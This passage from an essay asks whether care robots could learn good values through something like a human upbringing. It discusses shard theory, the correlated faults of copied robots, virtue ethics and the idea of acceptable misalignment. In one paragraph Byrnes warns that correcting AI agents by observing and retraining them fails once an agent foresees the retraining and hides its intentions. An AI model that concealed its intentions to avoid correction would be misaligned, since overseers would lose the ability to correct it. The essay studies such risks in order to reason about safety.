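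Engineers could try to build in the missing drives, and affective coupling is a simple attempt at one of them. But Byrnes, who works on this problem, says nobody yet knows how the brain produces its social rewards. He does expect that some combination of rewards and training would produce a capable and compassionate AI, since people can be both. Human upbringing therefore gives him some hope that a solution exists, but it doesn't show what that solution is.

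Byrnes is less worried about today's language models. They get most of their behaviour by imitating human writing, so when one seems kind, he treats this as some evidence that it will behave kindly. His view is nearly the opposite of Morasso's, because he thinks the most dangerous robot would be one that learned everything from rewarded experience, and so learned most like a child. A robot that starts from a language model has at least picked up some habits from people who had childhoods. But those habits may not carry over to its movements, and Byrnes sees signs that training models for performance can weaken them.

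### Values from a history of rewards

Shard theory, which the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, suggests that children may need to inherit less than Byrnes thinks. Genes can't easily make a baby value honesty or friendship, because the baby's brain hasn't formed those concepts yet and the genes contain no information about where in the brain those concepts will end up. Pope and Turner therefore think that genes provide fairly simple reward circuits and ways of learning, and that detailed values form during a person's life.

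For example, a baby happens to drink some juice. The sweetness triggers a reward, which strengthens the thoughts and movements that led to the juice. After many such episodes, the child has a set of learned tendencies that become active when she sees juice or thinks she could get some, and that push her towards plans for getting it. Turner and Pope call such a set a shard of value. An adult has many shards, which came from different rewards in different situations and compete to influence what the person does. Concern for a friend could develop in a similar way from years of rewarding moments together.

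The theory helps explain why people don't just chase whatever their brains reward. Someone may refuse a pleasant but addictive drug because becoming an addict conflicts with values they already have. Byrnes uses the same example to make the more worrying point that, although avoiding addiction seems sensible to the person who does it, a programmer who had written that person's reward function would have failed to predict what the person ended up wanting.

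If shard theory is right, engineers could raise a good robot with some simple rewards and a suitable sequence of experiences, without copying human nature in detail. This makes the third premise more plausible, but we still wouldn't know which simple rewards are enough. A baby's rewards probably include being held and seeing a familiar face, so they draw her towards people from the start. A robot that earns its reward by delivering drinks would presumably develop values about drinks. Turner and Pope don't deny that babies start with reward circuits, so they disagree with Byrnes mainly about how elaborate the social circuits have to be. Nobody has raised a robot in a way that would settle this.

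Shard theory also implies that values depend heavily on each learner's history. Two robots with identical rewards could come to value different things if one worked on a floor where residents chat and the other on a floor where most are asleep.

### How good are the adults?

The second premise is that upbringing makes people reliable enough to live with. Most people keep their promises and leave strangers unharmed, but some well-brought-up people steal from their employers, and some carers hit residents. Societies therefore also rely on locks, inspections, courts and colleagues who might report what they see. People behave reliably partly because of these safeguards. A robot that learned as much from its upbringing as the average person does would need similar supervision.

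A lack of power also restrains people. Byrnes recalls that Europeans in the Americas could have traded peacefully with the people who lived there, but often gained more by killing or enslaving them and taking what they had. These Europeans had human social drives and human childhoods, and many were presumably decent neighbours at home. Byrnes also points out that working adults could rob their frail retired parents, but mostly don't want to. Upbringing can evidently produce both kinds of conduct. A care-home robot would work with people who can't easily resist it or complain, and human conduct most needs watching in that situation.

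Children do much of their moral learning while they are weak. A two-year-old who hits someone to see what happens rarely does much damage, and her parents can pick her up and carry her away. A robot would have its full strength from the first day unless its makers limited it. Parents also correct a child before she can plan around them. Byrnes warns that the usual method of fixing AI agents, watching what they do and retraining them if it's wrong, will fail once an agent can foresee the retraining and hide its intentions.

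People also find each other easier to live with because they can often guess what someone will do by imagining themselves in the same position. This may not work with AI. Aeon's *Raising Good Robots* recounts the second game of the 2016 match between the Go champion Lee Sedol and the program AlphaGo. AlphaGo's 37th move was so unlike expert human play that some commentators thought it was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. The result of a Go game shows whether an unexpected move worked, but staff might have no comparable way to tell whether a robot was right to do something equally strange with a resident.

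### One childhood, a thousand robots

Robots also differ from people in that engineers can copy them. Wallach sees this as an advantage, because if one system's moral education succeeded, engineers might transfer its software to others instead of educating each one separately. Twenty years of careful upbringing, though too expensive for a single robot, might be worth the expense if it served a million.

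Copying also changes how faults are distributed. Suppose 1,000 carers, who all had different childhoods, each have an independent 1% chance of a serious hidden fault, such as ignoring people who can't call out. About ten will have it, and almost certainly no more than about twenty. Now suppose 1,000 robots run copies of one policy, which has a 1% chance of the same fault. The expected number of faulty robots is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that none has the fault and a 1% chance that all of them do.

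Colleagues become less useful as a safeguard too. If two carers work the same shift, the chance that both have the fault is

$$0.01 \times 0.01 = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

so when one carer ignores the silent woman, the other will probably notice her. With two copies of the same robot, the chance that both ignore her is still 1 in 100. A home could use robots with different upbringings, but it would then lose much of the saving that Wallach describes.

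Copying robots makes repairs easier, since engineers who find a fault in one can correct it in all of them with a software update, which they couldn't do with 1,000 human carers. But someone has to notice the fault first, and identical robots will all fail in the same situations, which may be ones nobody thought to check.

Even a perfect imitation of human upbringing might not make robots behave well enough. Wallach points out that a machine that performed like a human would sometimes act immorally, which people may not accept from machines, and that moral perfection may be impossible to compute.

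### Does the robot need the right reasons?

Suppose that upbringing works and the robot looks in on the silent woman every night. Many philosophers in Aristotle's tradition would still deny that the robot is virtuous, because a virtuous person does the right thing for the right reasons, with fitting feelings and from a settled character. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* applies this to machines ("phronesis" is Aristotle's word for practical wisdom). An artificial agent might act just as a virtuous person would, but its behaviour might not show why it acted. On this view, acting for the right reasons requires experiencing a situation as calling for a response, and machines that work by finding patterns don't experience anything.

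In *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, Sharkey (2020) is also sceptical. Robots that their makers call "ethical" function only in very limited settings, and Sharkey questions whether the word is justified. Sharkey recommends keeping robots out of roles that demand moral understanding.

Those who ask only for functional morality, a working ability to respond to moral considerations, set a lower standard. Wallach expects many degrees of moral sensitivity between simple safety features and genuine moral agency, and wants to restrict each system to settings where people can rely on it. In practice this comes close to Sharkey's advice, although Wallach is more hopeful about how far those settings could expand.

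In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, published in Philosophy Now, James Moor describes explicit ethical agents as acting "from ethics, not merely according to ethics", because they can identify ethical information and work out what to do when principles conflict. He suggests that programming may be the best way to give a robot this knowledge. If so, a robot programmed with ethical rules might act from ethics sooner than one raised to behave well.

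The dispute is hard to settle partly because "for the right reasons" can mean two things. It can mean that the robot responds to what matters in a situation. A robot that visits the silent woman because she may need help will also visit a new resident who can't speak, while a robot that has only learned to stop at room 12 won't. Staff can test for this difference by moving her to another room. The phrase can also mean that the robot consciously appreciates those reasons. Nobody knows how to test for that, but a home could rely on the robot's visits even if the robot had no such appreciation.

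Critics could reply that in people, reliable conduct and feeling go together. Aristotle distinguishes a virtuous person, who wants to do the right thing, from a merely self-controlled one, who does it against their inclinations. Self-control is less dependable because it can fail when someone is tired or tempted. But a similar distinction applies to machines that feel nothing. A robot whose learned policy favours rushing, but which is held back by a filter, will rush when the filter fails, while one whose policy favours walking slowly will usually do so with or without the filter. Designers can aim for the second kind of robot without deciding whether it feels anything.

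*Virtue* may still be a useful word for their goal. *Virtue and artificial moral intelligence* treats virtue as something an agent develops in stages, and recommends judging both an action and the disposition behind it. *Virtues for AI* argues that AI systems are so unlike people that they need virtues of their own. One such virtue might be a robot's disposition to call a nurse whenever its estimate of someone's condition is uncertain, which would be a poor habit in an experienced nurse.

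### More like a dog than a child

The argument from upbringing treats a robot as a future member of the moral community, but van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, prefer to compare robots with animals. They discuss robots capable of open-ended learning, which may acquire abilities and goals that nobody anticipated, and they doubt that either of the usual ways to make such robots safe will work.

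One way to make robots behave well is to create an artificial moral agent, which would choose to follow moral standards as people do. They consider this unrealistic because it might require something like consciousness, which has no agreed account. Using such a being as a tool would also be ethically questionable. And even if engineers succeeded, the agent might not share their values. Parents face this problem too, since a child can grow up thoughtful and sincere and still reject much of what they taught her.

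The other way is to give the robot a complete set of values and rules for ranking them. Someone would have to choose the values on everyone's behalf, and a short list would leave too much open to interpretation while a long one would contain conflicts. People's values also change, and engineers might not manage to express them fully in a machine. Van Lier and colleagues conclude from these four difficulties that full alignment with human values is impossible. The difficulties are better evidence that it is out of reach for now, but that is enough to support their main point that people should ask what risks they can accept from a robot that will sometimes get things wrong.

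Their example is a playground. Nobody can stop children from falling, but designers can keep the climbing frames low and the ground soft. The remaining risk is acceptable only if it meets three conditions:

- It is limited. This depends on how likely and severe the harm is, and also on how many people it could affect, how vulnerable they are and whether anyone could undo it.
- It is justified to the people who bear it. That an organisation or a majority accepts a risk doesn't make it fair to everyone else.
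- People can revise their judgment. Hotter summers, for instance, have made some playground equipment hot enough to burn children.

The second condition deals well with the robot that parks itself in front of a woman's chair to stop her from wandering. The night staff accept this, but it restricts the woman's movement and nobody has asked her.

People live with dogs without expecting them to understand ethics. They can't predict everything a dog will do, but they know roughly what it can do from its body, its past behaviour and its surroundings, and they put up fences to suit. Van Lier and colleagues want robots to be predictable in this limited way. They recommend making a robot's appearance match its abilities, so that a robot that can't see doesn't have eyes, for example. A group of experts would decide where it may work. It would then learn under supervision in an organisation such as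 a museum or hospital, and the behaviours that proved acceptable there would set the limits on what it could learn in people's homes.

This demands less of the robot than upbringing does, and some of the protection holds whatever the robot learns. For example, a robot without arms can't force a drink on anyone. But people have had thousands of years to get used to dogs, and a software update can change a robot's behavior overnight in a way that a dog's doesn't change. The comparison is therefore more convincing for a robot that has stopped learning, or learns only within narrow limits, than for the open-ended learners that van Lier and colleagues have in mind.

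The plan also relies on organisations to find out what can go wrong. A care home has staff who can supervise the robot, but the residents would bear the risks of the trial, and some can't consent or leave the room. By van Lier and colleagues' standard for justifying a risk, the robot should probably spend its early years in a museum, where visitors who dislike it can walk away.
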